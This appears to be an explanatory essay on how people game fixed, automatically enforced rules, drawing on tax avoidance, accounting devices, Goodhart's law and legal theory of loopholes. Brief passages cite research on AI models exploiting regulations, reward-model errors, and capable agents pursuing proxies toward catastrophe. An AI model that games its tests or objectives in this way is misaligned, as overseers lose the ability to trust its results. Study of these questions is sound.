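# How People Game Fixed, Automatically Enforced Rules

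## What it means to obey a rule and defeat its purpose

People game a rule when they change their behaviour to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. Taxpayers, banks, employees and motorists all do it. Tax lawyers call much of it avoidance, economists write about loopholes, and some sociologists of law call it creative compliance. Rulemakers usually respond by rewriting the rule to close the loophole. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a study in which AI models search real regulations for exploits, calls such a rewrite a patch.

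A fixed rule is one whose wording and tests cannot change after adoption, so nobody can patch it. Automatic enforcement means applying a rule to every case by a set procedure, with no discretion and no lapses. People subject to a rule that is both fixed and automatically enforced have no official to bribe or wear down and no legislature to lobby, but they can still study the rule.

### Tests and purposes

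The purpose of a rule is the result that people made it to bring about. Its test is whatever the wording tells an enforcer to check. Legislators who want fewer head injuries among motorcyclists require a helmet, because a police officer can see a helmet. An employer who wants letters typed pays by the keystroke, because a counter on the typewriter can register keystrokes. The economists Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, describe what came of that pay scheme at the manufacturer Lincoln Electric. One typist began to earn far more than her colleagues. She was eating lunch at her desk with one hand and using the other to hammer whichever key lay nearest. The counter was accurate and the company paid what it had promised, which makes this a small case of automatic enforcement working perfectly. (Economists often file such stories under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends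 to stop measuring well once rewards depend on it.)

A person can also break a rule without defeating its purpose. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models treat requests to get round rules, gives the example of a staff member who uses an alarmed, emergency-only exit during a fire drill because the accessible route is blocked and a wheelchair user needs to get out. This violates the rule's wording but harms nothing the rule protects. An enforcer who checks only the wording will penalise the staff member as well as paying the typist.

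A loophole is a course of action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose would forbid. Someone can use one by honestly misreading the rule, but to game the rule they have to understand roughly what the rulemaker wanted and prefer something else. *Learning Loopholes*, a set of four studies with 733 participants in the United States, found that children start using loopholes at around age five or six and expect to get in less trouble for it than for open disobedience.

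Adults make the same calculation about tax. Avoidance reduces a tax bill by means the person claims are lawful, while evasion breaks the rule and hides the breach. *Tax gaps* (2025), an estimate by the British tax authority, HMRC, of the tax it fails to collect, describes avoidance as keeping to the letter of the law but not its spirit, and counts evasion separately. For 2023–24 it put avoidance at £0.7 billion, 1% of the shortfall, and evasion at 14%. These shares are a poor guide to how common gaming is, because HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative and separately counts losses from differing legal interpretations, another 12%.

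### Four responses to law

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet has spent decades interviewing the lawyers, accountants and bankers who help clients obey a law while defeating its purpose. Her paper *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. Committed compliance is paying willingly, and capitulative compliance is complaining but paying anyway. Non-compliance includes inventing expenses or taking cash out of the country in a suitcase. In creative compliance, someone with enough money or know-how has lawyers repackage the same affairs so that they arguably fall outside a costly law or inside a favourable one. The tax goes unpaid, as it does in non-compliance, but the creative complier can argue that the law allowed it.

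McBarnet points out that a claim that a scheme is lawful is only an argument until a court has ruled, and that many schemes succeed because no one contests them. Even a scheme that fails in court seldom brings the penalties or disgrace of fraud, since its user was applying the law, however badly. She has called this protection "fraud insurance".

McBarnet argues that bad drafting alone does not produce creative compliance. It also takes people who treat law as material to work on. These people look for gaps, which let them ask "where does it say I can't do that?", and for express exemptions, into which they can reshape what they were already doing. They also look for precise definitions or thresholds. McBarnet thinks rigid wording often serves them better than vague wording, because an exact line lets them see how far they have to move to be clear of it.

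Her example of British national insurance, a payroll charge on employers as well as employees, shows how the materials combine. No contributions were due on pay in shares, so financial firms paid large bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash at once. Legislators then extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but did not trade on a recognised exchange.

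### The orphan subsidiary

McBarnet's most detailed case comes from company accounts. British law required a parent company to publish accounts that covered its subsidiaries as well as itself, so that investors and lenders would see the whole of what it controlled and it could not park losses or debts in a separate company. For this the law needed a definition of a subsidiary. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if either of two things was true:

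- A owned more than half of B's equity capital, or
- A controlled the composition of B's board of directors.

One of the simplest ways for company A to control company B without making it a subsidiary was to divide B's shares equally into two classes, ordinary and preference. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares, so A did not own more than half of B. Each shareholder appointed half the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board either. But each of A's directors had two votes, and each of the bank's had one. On a board of six, A's side would win every vote by six to three, so A ran B completely.

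B could now borrow heavily, for instance to pay for a takeover, without the debt or any losses appearing in A's group accounts. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) lists the controls that depend on these reported figures. Lenders often reserve the right to call in a loan if debt rises too high relative to equity, shareholders may have the right to call a meeting at a similar trigger, and bonuses follow reported profit. Suppose, as a simplification, that A has £100 million of equity and £80 million of debt, and that its lender can call in the loan once debt exceeds equity. A then borrows another £60 million through B. A and B, which it controls, now owe £140 million between them, but A's group accounts show only £80 million, so the lender cannot call in the loan. Banks themselves marketed such off-balance-sheet devices, so one department could be selling a client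 the means to get around the conditions on another department's loan.

The authorities had unintentionally helped companies that used orphan subsidiaries. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it. The directors argued that they controlled it in substance and that including it gave a truer picture. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the statutory definitions. After that, the best defence for users of orphan subsidiaries was that the law required them to leave B out, because it failed both tests.

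Moving or relabeling an activity so that lighter rules apply to it, while its substance stays the same, is usually called regulatory arbitrage. An early example came from banks after the first Basel agreement of 1988, which set international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. The agreement gave most credit to capital that a bank need never repay. By 1989, some preference shares were permanent in legal form, and so could count as the best kind of capital, but their terms let the bank redeem them after five years. McBarnet records the bankers' argument that the rules should treat risk as gone when it really has left the bank, which seems right. Whether a given deal is gaming therefore depends on whether it moves the risk or only relabels it.

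### Three hard cases

A definition based on purpose needs a way to tell gaming from an ordinary response to a rule. The House of Lords provided a helpful one in a tax appeal, *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v. Willoughby* (1997). Lord Nolan accepted that people avoid tax when they reduce their bill without bearing the economic consequences that Parliament intended to accompany the reduction. People who take up an option the law offers and do bear those consequences are only mitigating tax, and accepting a relief that Parliament deliberately made available is not avoidance.

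A smoker who quits because of a tobacco tax is not gaming it, even though the tax caused the change and the smoker now pays less of it. If legislators wanted less smoking, quitting fulfills their purpose. If they only wanted revenue, the treasury loses some, but the smoker has still gone without tobacco, as someone who avoids the tax ordinarily must. A smoker who switched to a nearly identical product just outside the legal definition of tobacco would be gaming the tax.

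California told motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and in Jehiel and Newman's account the riders soon strapped them to their arms. This plainly defeats the rule's purpose, since a helmet on the arm doesn't protect the head, but it's less clear that the riders obeyed the rule. Most English speakers would deny that a helmet on the elbow is being worn in the relevant sense. California's code now requires the helmet to be on the head, with the straps fastened, and to fit securely. Whether conduct like this is gaming or a plain breach depends partly on who or what applies the rule. Even under the original wording, a judge could have used common sense to find a breach, but a procedure that checks only for a helmet somewhere on the rider would have found none.

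McBarnet's example of the university boilers is the hardest of the three. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel and paid the VAT, which it could reclaim as a commercial enterprise. It then sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT, so the same fuel heated the same rooms and nobody bore the tax.

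That looks like gaming, but the university could cite the *Willoughby* case in its defence. Professor Willoughby had put retirement savings into offshore insurance bonds linked to investments that he could choose himself, with no British tax on the gains until the bonds paid out. The tax authority argued that he was in substance running his own portfolio. The judges disagreed, because he owned only the insurer's promise, not the investments, and would have suffered if the insurer had failed. A university could likewise argue that it no longer owns boilers, only a contract for hot water. But the cases probably differ because Parliament had written a tax regime for offshore policies in 1984, which included a later charge, whereas nobody had designed one for institutions that buy hot water from boilers in their own basements. So the boiler sale is gaming, though less clearly than the helmet.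 The tax authority lost *Willoughby* even though both sides used the definition of avoidance that its own barrister had proposed.

Some rules have a less definite purpose than this, or none. *Interpreting Tax Statutes* (2007) points out that where legislation has no coherent policy behind it, judges cannot be expected to supply one. Nobody can game such a rule in any clear sense, because it has no purpose to defeat. Lord Hoffmann, who sat in *Willoughby*, went further. He said that successfully avoiding a tax that Parliament intended to impose should be "a contradiction in terms", a remark that Bloom, a barrister, discusses in an article on British and Australian tax avoidance. If courts give effect to intention, then either the scheme fails or Parliament never meant to tax it. This is a persuasive account of what judges should do, but it relies on someone with the authority to read for intention,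 and automatic enforcement of a fixed text removes that person.

### Hollowing out and drift

Drift occurs when a rule loses its effect because its enforcers acquire other aims, read the words differently or try less hard. Hollowing out occurs when a rule achieves its purpose less and less over time, even though its text and enforcement stay the same. If police enforcing California's original helmet law grew bored and ignored bareheaded riders, that would be drift. If they kept stopping every rider without a helmet while more and more riders wore one on the arm, the law would be hollowing out. Head injuries would rise in both cases, so an observer could not tell from the injury figures alone which was happening. Hollowing out can also happen without gaming, as when a fixed fine deters people less because prices have risen.

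Automatic enforcement rules out drift but does nothing to stop gaming, because penalties apply only to breaches and, as Jehiel and Newman say of loopholes, there is no violation to punish. McBarnet describes the problem as one of enforceability rather than enforcement, because an agency cannot impose sanctions until it has defeated the claim to have complied. An automatic procedure never contests that claim, because it only runs the test, which the conduct passes.

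Better enforcement may push people towards gaming. For example, a taxpayer might be able to save £100 either by evasion or through a lawful scheme that costs £60 in fees. If evaders face a £500 fine and a one-in-ten chance of being caught, evasion has an expected cost of £50 and is the cheaper choice. If the enforcer catches every evader, evasion costs £500, and a taxpayer who cares only about money will buy the scheme instead.

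When people obey an ordinary law but defeat its purpose, legislators can amend it, as they did in response to the helmets, the share bonuses and the orphan subsidiary. Nobody can amend a fixed rule. If such a rule is also enforced every time, will people still learn to defeat its purpose, and will it achieve less and less as they learn?

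## The argument that fixed rules lose their effect

The usual reason for expecting people to make a fixed rule less effective over time is Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about central banks. In the early 1970s several countries tried to control inflation by managing the quantity of money. Each targeted the measure of money that had moved most closely with national income, and by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever measure a country had targeted. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on a little observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known wording, "When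 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020).

Goodhart's own equation for how the demand for money in Britain depended on incomes and interest rates failed within a couple of years. He puts much of the blame on the Bank's decision to lift its limits on lending. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again, which inflated the measured quantity of money without any extra spending. Goodhart's law therefore covers a good deal more than gaming, since these borrowers had no test to satisfy.

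At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell was writing about gaming itself. He argued that the more weight decision-makers put on a number, the harder people will work to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to track. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, which paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

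The economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason. When a government changes how it controls people, their incentives change and they behave differently, so a forecast based on their old behaviour will be wrong. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart says that his own law contains the core of this argument and adds that officials who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, and may go easy on people who are manipulating the result. Automatic enforcement prevents this kind of drift, but it doesn't prevent the response that Lucas described, which doesn't depend on officials.

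These laws describe what happens when someone starts to use a measure. They don't imply that the measure keeps getting worse as long as people use it, which would have to be true for fixed rules to gradually lose their effect.

### How a test and its purpose come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, try to separate the different things people mean by Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a metric, M, and permits anything that scores at least c on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. For a rule, G is the purpose and M is the test, and fixing the rule means keeping both M and c the same.

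They distinguish four variants. In the regressional variant, M is G plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high M also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Taller people play better on average, but the very tallest will not be as good as the trend suggests. In the extremal variant, selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds, as when a storm blows harder than a wind gauge can register. In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals breaks the link.

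Gaming belongs to the adversarial variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide further. They use the name adversarial misalignment for cases in which the regulator has given the agent no incentive. The agent simply has its own goal, and it selects among the options knowing that the regulator will later select on M. Their formal model of Campbell's law is a case of this. Write X for whatever the test picks up besides the purpose, H for the agent's goal and N for the quantity on which the agent selects. Then:

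- M = G + X
- N = H × X

If X averages zero and is unrelated to H, the agent can't learn anything about H from N alone. But suppose, for simplicity, that H and X can each be only +1 or −1. The agent promotes the options for which H × X is +1, and in half of these both numbers are −1, which is bad for the agent. The regulator then looks for a high M, so it tends to throw out the options in which X is −1. This leaves the options in which H is +1, so the agent has got the regulator to do half of its selecting.

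Manheim and Garrabrant call the remaining cases cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to kill them. In these cases the regulator has attached a reward or penalty to the test, so the agent's goal changes from H to H + M. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes some other cause of M that the regulator either could not see or had only ever seen at one value. Breeding cobras was such a cause, and so was hammering a spare key at Lincoln Electric, which presumably nobody did before the company paid by the keystroke. The orphan subsidiary also fits, since the companies that used it changed how many votes a director had.

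In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent has the same incentive but doesn't change the process that produces the metric M. It only selects existing cases that score well. Campbell described employment offices that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Since enforcement makes people care about passing the test, most gaming of enforced rules is some kind of cobra effect. But the formulas cover only one agent facing one regulator, and a follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, criticises the adversarial section as incomplete and too closely tied to that case. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) later gave a longer list of failures in systems with several agents, including failing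 to coordinate and feeding in false inputs. For fixed rules, the important omission is copying, which a single-agent model cannot represent. Most people who use a tax scheme, for example, did not invent it.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the four variants tend to appear one after another as optimisation increases, with the adversarial one last, and that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything. A legislature that tries out a rule for a year before making it permanent may see very little gaming, because the people who have found the best ways around it have an incentive to hide them while the legislature can still change the wording.

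### When pursuing the test does harm

A test can stop being informative without making anything worse. Mathematicians have recently worked out when optimising a proxy stops helping and when it does damage. In their models, this depends largely on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large, which statisticians describe by the tail of the gap's distribution. Human height has a light tail because nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people are thousands of times as rich as average.

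In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) define the measure M as the goal G plus a gap, and for most of their results they assume the gap is independent of G. They then select the options with the highest M and examine how G changes among them as they select a smaller fraction of the total.

When both the goal and the gap follow a normal distribution, the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, while the correlation between M and G among the survivors falls extremely slowly towards zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign and gives a formula for it. If the goal and the gap are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the gap, about 80% of any rise in a high threshold is a real gain in the goal.

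If the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the gap follows an exponential distribution, the goal instead rises for a while and then levels off. Selecting harder after that doesn't improve the goal, but it does no harm either.

The harmful case arises when the goal is bounded in the same way and the gap follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. The goal first rises, then falls sharply to the level it would have with no selection. Given only that a power-law gap exceeds some value, the expected excess is proportional to that value. An option with a poor G needs a bigger gap to pass the threshold, so it overshoots by more on average. Among the options that pass, the highest-scoring ones therefore tend to be the worst.

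El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give rough thresholds for cases where the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, even extreme scores remain a good guide.

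The result can be even worse when the gap depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which selection drives the goal down without limit, even though the gap averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the gap's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. In a milder example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large gaps occur with small values of the goal, and selection pushes the goal to its minimum of zero.

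Whether errors have light or heavy tails in practice has to be measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found errors consistent with light tails. It also warns that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future sources of reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will become harmful. This would matter a great deal to the author of a fixed rule, who has to choose a threshold once and cannot change it later.

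It is doubtful how far these results apply to gaming. The gap in these models is a random draw from a distribution that nobody controls, and Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that they considered no adversarial player. A tax adviser, by contrast, designs arrangements in which the gap is as large as the client requires. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether bad actors could deliberately make the tail heavier, but leave the question open. If they could, the result might resemble the example in which the goal falls without limit, because people who profit from defeating a rule's purpose have reason to create large gaps where that purpose is served worst.

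Another mismatch is that the threshold in the theorems keeps rising, whereas a fixed rule's threshold stays the same. A parent company that holds exactly half the equity of its orphan subsidiary is far from the tail of any distribution, because it only has to land on the right side of the threshold. Thomas and Uminsky recount how some English hospitals in the 2000s responded to a target for emergency department waiting times by making patients wait in queues of ambulances and turning stretchers in hallways into "beds". Officially, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but in a survey only 69% said that they had. A light-tailed gap would not have protected that target, because the hospitals did not need extreme scores. Tails probably matter more where the reward keeps rising with the score, as it did for the typist.

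### Avoidance without re-regulation

None of this mathematics describes how rules and gaming develop over time. The best starting point for that is the work of Edward Kane, an economist who has studied banking regulation since the 1970s. Kane calls the process the regulatory dialectic, borrowing from Hegel. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), he treats regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis, which then becomes the next thesis.

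Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, tries to explain what had happened to American banks over the previous two decades. He hypothesizes that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the agencies supervising them. When technology and markets change quickly, avoidance speeds up and re-regulation slows down, which can overwhelm the traditional rules. Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, adds that the game between the two sides "has no stationary equilibrium" and that the authorities "will always be playing from behind".

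One of Kane's examples concerns deposit insurance. The American government insures bank deposits only up to a cap, which in 2012 was 250,000 dollars per depositor at each bank. A firm called Promontory ran a network that split large deposits among member banks so that each piece fell below the cap. One depositor could insure as much as 50 million dollars this way, spread across at least 200 banks. More than 3,000 institutions had joined the network. Kane thinks that such wide use gives an innovation something close to a squatter's right, because authorities are reluctant to undo it. If he is right, many rules that legislators could amend are fixed in practice, so ordinary rules differ less from truly fixed ones than they seem to.

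If nobody can re-regulate at all, an avoidance device becomes a safer investment. Suppose a device costs £500 to set up and saves its user £100 a year. It loses money if legislators usually close such devices within three years, but if nobody can ever close it, it recovers its cost after five years and saves £100 a year from then on. Lobbying to change the rule also becomes pointless, so some of the money once spent on lobbyists may go to designers of devices instead.

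But a fixed rule also gives the people under it no new wording to exploit. In Kane's account, each new rule brings new loopholes, some of which lobbyists put there on purpose. The process never settles partly because each side keeps responding to the other. Once one side stops responding, it could settle, either at a level where the rule still does some good or at one where it does none.

### Four premises

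The argument that a fixed rule loses its effect even under perfect enforcement can now be set out in full:

1. A rule written in advance leaves gaps, or loopholes.
2. The people under the rule find some of these gaps.
3. Their finds accumulate, because a device that has worked goes on working and other people copy it.
4. Nobody can close the gaps, because nobody can change the rule.

It is supposed to follow that the rule hollows out.

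The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, though a gap can close without anyone changing the rule. A legislature might pass a separate law against the same conduct, or the device used to exploit the gap might depend on a financial product that banks stop selling. The first two premises are empirical, but few people would deny them outright. Together, however, they show only that some people will game the rule.

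Without the third premise, the argument would not predict a continuing decline. If people forgot devices as fast as they found them, or if each device worked for only one user, gaming would rise to some level and stay there. The rule would lose some of its effect at first and then lose no more. Goodhart's central banks would also fit that pattern, with one breakdown soon after adoption and nothing in particular afterwards. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to show that knowledge of gaps builds up and spreads.

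Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A growing number of people might come to serve a rule's purpose without looking for a way round it, and they could make up for those who have learned to game it. Kane himself compares regulation to bringing up children. Parents hope that a child who at first obeys for rewards will come to take pride in living up to the rules, at which point "enforcement problems melt away". Some adults presumably come to accept rules in the same way. The argument must therefore also assume that any such change is too small or too slow to matter.

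### A toy model of the decline

Some invented numbers help to show how much the premises deliver. Suppose that a share g of the people under a rule could ever game it. The rest lack the money or the advice, or their affairs leave nothing to rearrange. Each year a fraction p of the potential gamers who have not yet started do so, and nobody who starts ever stops. After t years, the fraction of potential gamers who have not started is (1 − p)ᵗ. If everyone counts equally towards the rule's purpose, and gaming cancels a person's whole contribution, the share of the rule's original effect that is left is

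1 − g(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)

With g = 0.6 and p = 0.1, the rule loses 6 percentage points of its effect in the first year and a little over 2 in the tenth. About 61% of the effect is left after 10 years and 42.5% after 30. After that, the effect barely changes, because nearly everyone who can game the rule already does. It never falls below 40%, which is 1 − g.

The speed of learning does not affect that floor. If p is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the effect falls to 50% within five years and to 42% within ten, then levels off at the same value. Slowing the spread of devices would delay the decline but would not change the final level.

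The effect vanishes only if g keeps rising towards 1. Suppose that each year 2% of the people who still cannot game the rule become able to, and that from the following year they are as likely to start as anyone else in the pool. The floor then disappears, although its disappearance takes a long time to notice.

| Years since adoption | Effect left if g stays at 0.6 | Effect left if g keeps rising |
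|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 58% |
| 30 | 42.5% | 29% |
| 100 | 40% | 7% |

After ten years the two cases are only three points apart, and real measurements of a rule's effect are unlikely to be precise enough to detect that difference. An observer therefore could not tell whether the effect was heading for 40% or for zero.

The model makes two simplifications that matter. It counts large and small banks equally, so a rule whose purpose depends on a few big firms could lose most of its effect while g is still tiny. In the model, people also discover gaming independently, at a constant rate. If they mostly copy each other, gaming will start slowly, accelerate and then level off, and a rule might look sound for years before it begins to fail. Even with both simplifications corrected, g must rise for the rule to lose all its effect, because a person who can never game the rule still contributes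 something to its purpose.

So the four premises, even with the extra assumption, support only the conclusion that a fixed rule's effect declines towards a floor. The claim that fixed rules eventually stop working altogether needs a fifth premise, that the share of people able to game them keeps growing until it includes practically everyone. Kane's work on banks suggests one way this could happen, since new technology can open ways around a rule that didn't exist when the rule was written. Advice might also get cheaper, so that everyone could afford methods once reserved for rich clients.

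A theorem about AI agents suggests that people's growing ability to find gaps could be enough on its own to make a fixed rule lose its effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a proxy for what its designers want, when the proxy can carry only a limited amount of information about their aims. However small that amount, some proxy leads the agent to improve on the existing state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing such a proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the amount of information is astronomically large. The theorem concerns one agent maximising a reward, so it applies to taxpayers and banks only by analogy. But a fixed rule also carries a fixed amount of information about its purpose. It could work tolerably well while most people are poor at searching for gaps, and then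 fail once they get better at it.

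## Why rules written in advance leave gaps

The first premise of the argument is that a rule written in advance leaves gaps. Lawyers and economists have explained this in several ways, and how to avoid the gaps depends on which explanation is right. Rulemakers could learn more before writing if the gaps come from ignorance, or spend more if they come from saving money. But neither remedy would work if gaps arise because people want a rule to do several things at once.

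### Cases that nobody foresaw

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" plainly covers the cars, buses and motorcycles the rule's drafters had in mind, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges "open texture" and thinks every general term in ordinary language has it. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but can't eliminate it, because they use general terms too.

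Hart still thought that most cases were plain. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits a 1958 debate in which the legal theorist Lon Fuller disagreed, arguing that a rule's wording could never settle a case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that veterans mount in the park as a memorial.

Better drafting removes some of the doubt. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, describes a test on about 10,000 contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on events under written rules for deciding who has won. A language model graded the wording of each contract for ten kinds of flaw. Given one contract that had ended in a dispute and one that had not, a program using only those grades picked the disputed one about three times in four. The flaws that best predicted a dispute were a vague central question, uncertainty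 about which person or body counted, and no named source for settling the result. Drafters can avoid all three, though the test's designers acknowledge that even perfect wording can't anticipate major changes in the world.

Hart argues that even a perfect language would leave gaps, because rulemakers don't know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring and, partly for that reason, haven't decided what they want in each. The people who wrote the park rule never weighed children's enjoyment of toy cars against peace and quiet, so they had no view for the rule to express. Hart says rules could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and people knew every way in which they could combine.

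Open texture means that a rule's wording gives no clear answer in some cases, whereas a loophole is something the wording permits. But automatic enforcement can turn doubtful cases into loopholes. Suppose the park installs a gate that stops anything with a number plate. The gate removes any doubt about what can enter, but it turns away ambulances and lets in unregistered quad bikes. Hart describes the general practice of picking a few features of the plain cases and treating them as decisive, whatever else is true of a case. This makes the rule predictable, but the rule-makers are then settling future cases "in the dark".

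The legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu apply the same idea to institutions. In *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2001), they argue that law is inherently incomplete, so someone must hold residual lawmaking power, which is the power to make law for the cases that existing law leaves open. In *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003), they compare courts with regulators. Courts act only after someone else starts a case, which may be too late to deter harm, while regulators can act on their own initiative. Under a fixed rule with automatic enforcement, neither has residual lawmaking power. The procedure allows whatever its test misses, so in practice the people under the rule decide what happens in the cases its author didn't foresee.

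### Knowing that something is missing

Most rulemakers know they have probably overlooked something, and they might hope to protect themselves by saying so in the rule. James Iredell, later a US Supreme Court justice, doubted in 1788 that a list of rights belonged in the Constitution. Any list would be incomplete, and he feared the government would feel free to violate any right left off it. *Loopholes* (Chung and Fortnow, 2014) models this worry as a game between a legislator, who writes a law and dies, and a judge, who has to apply it 200 years later.

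This game has many good actions and either one or two bad ones, with equal probability. Half of the cases that come up involve a bad action. The legislator can list the bad actions that come to mind, or write only that unfair actions are illegal. If the law doesn't mention the action in a case, the judge can rule immediately or make the effort to apply a fairness test, which gives the right answer with probability p.

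Suppose the legislator knows of one bad action and lists it, and the judge treats everything else as legal. The judge will make a mistake only if a second bad action exists, which has a probability of 1/2, and then comes up, which has a probability of 1/4, so the chance of error is 1/8. If the legislator lists nothing, the judge has no guidance and tests every action for fairness. If the test is right with probability p, the chance of error is 1 − p. So when p is greater than 7/8, the legislator does better to list nothing, even though he knows of one bad action. It is also reasonable for the judge to treat unlisted actions as legal if the test takes enough effort, because a longer list suggests that the legislator thought of more bad actions and missed fewer.

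Chung and Fortnow prove that adding a sentence saying the list isn't exhaustive leaves the outcome unchanged, because the sentence is not a credible sign of how much the legislator overlooked. They also retell a legend about an economist who wrote a detailed contract for a new house but forgot to mention the roof. When the roof leaked, he lost in court because the judge reasoned that anyone so thorough must have considered a leaky roof and decided to accept it.

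Automatic enforcement makes the legislator's choice simpler but leaves him with worse options. A procedure can't test for fairness, so a law against "unfair" actions would accomplish nothing. The legislator should list every bad action he can think of and accept the one-in-eight risk.

### Wanting several things at once

The legal scholar Leo Katz thinks that explanations like Hart's miss the main cause of loopholes. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he argues that most loopholes resemble the tricks politicians use to manipulate votes, and have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. Katz's 2011 blog post, *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, gives the example of the killer amendment, in which opponents of a popular bill add an amendment that a majority likes, and the amended bill then fails.

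Three legislators are enough to show how this can happen:

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Ben | Amended bill | Bill | No bill |
| Cal | No bill | Amended bill | Bill |

Ana and Ben would pass the original bill. Ben and Cal prefer the amended version, so the amendment succeeds. But Ana and Cal prefer no bill to the amended one, so it fails, even though nobody has changed their mind or misread the voting rules. Katz reads Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as implying that every halfway reasonable voting system is open to such manoeuvres. Katz argues that a law that weighs several criteria is in the same position as a legislature with several voters.

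Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni later worked this out formally. One example in their 2016 paper, *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, concerns duress, the defence for people forced to commit a crime. If gangsters threaten to burn a writer severely unless he helps to rob a bank, the law lets him help. If they only threaten to destroy his manuscript, he must refuse. If the manuscript is in a burning building, he may either let it burn or suffer severe burns to save it. No single scale can produce these three answers. If robbery ranks equally with severe burns, and severe burns rank equally with losing the manuscript, then robbery should rank equally with losing the manuscript, and the law should let him help with the robbery to save it.

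Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, consider people who change what is legal by adding or removing options. They show that a legal system can prevent this only if it ranks every possible option on one scale and always demands the highest-ranked option available. Self-defence law, for example, lets a person under deadly attack kill the attacker only if escape is impossible. Someone who wants to kill an enemy therefore has a reason to remove that option first by blocking his own escape route.

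Adding an option can change who wins a dispute, as when a fraudster sells the same land to three buyers. The first buyer doesn't register the purchase. The second knows about the first sale but buys and registers anyway. The third doesn't know about the first sale, doesn't check the register, and registers last. The first buyer has a better claim than the second, who acted in bad faith. The second has a better claim than the third, who registered later. The third has a better claim than the first, who never registered. If all three go to court, the winner would have lost to one of the other two alone, and so gains by bringing the remaining buyer into the case.

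A single scale would prevent these manoeuvres but would have absurd results. People should usually be free to choose between options that affect only themselves, so those options would have to rank equally. The law would then have to treat a benefit of a million dollars the same as a benefit of one dollar when deciding whether it justified putting someone else at risk. Legislators could instead add anti-evasion rules, such as one that keeps killing illegal for anyone who has blocked his own escape. Katz and Sandroni argue that such rules can limit manipulation but can't eliminate it, even with perfect enforcement.

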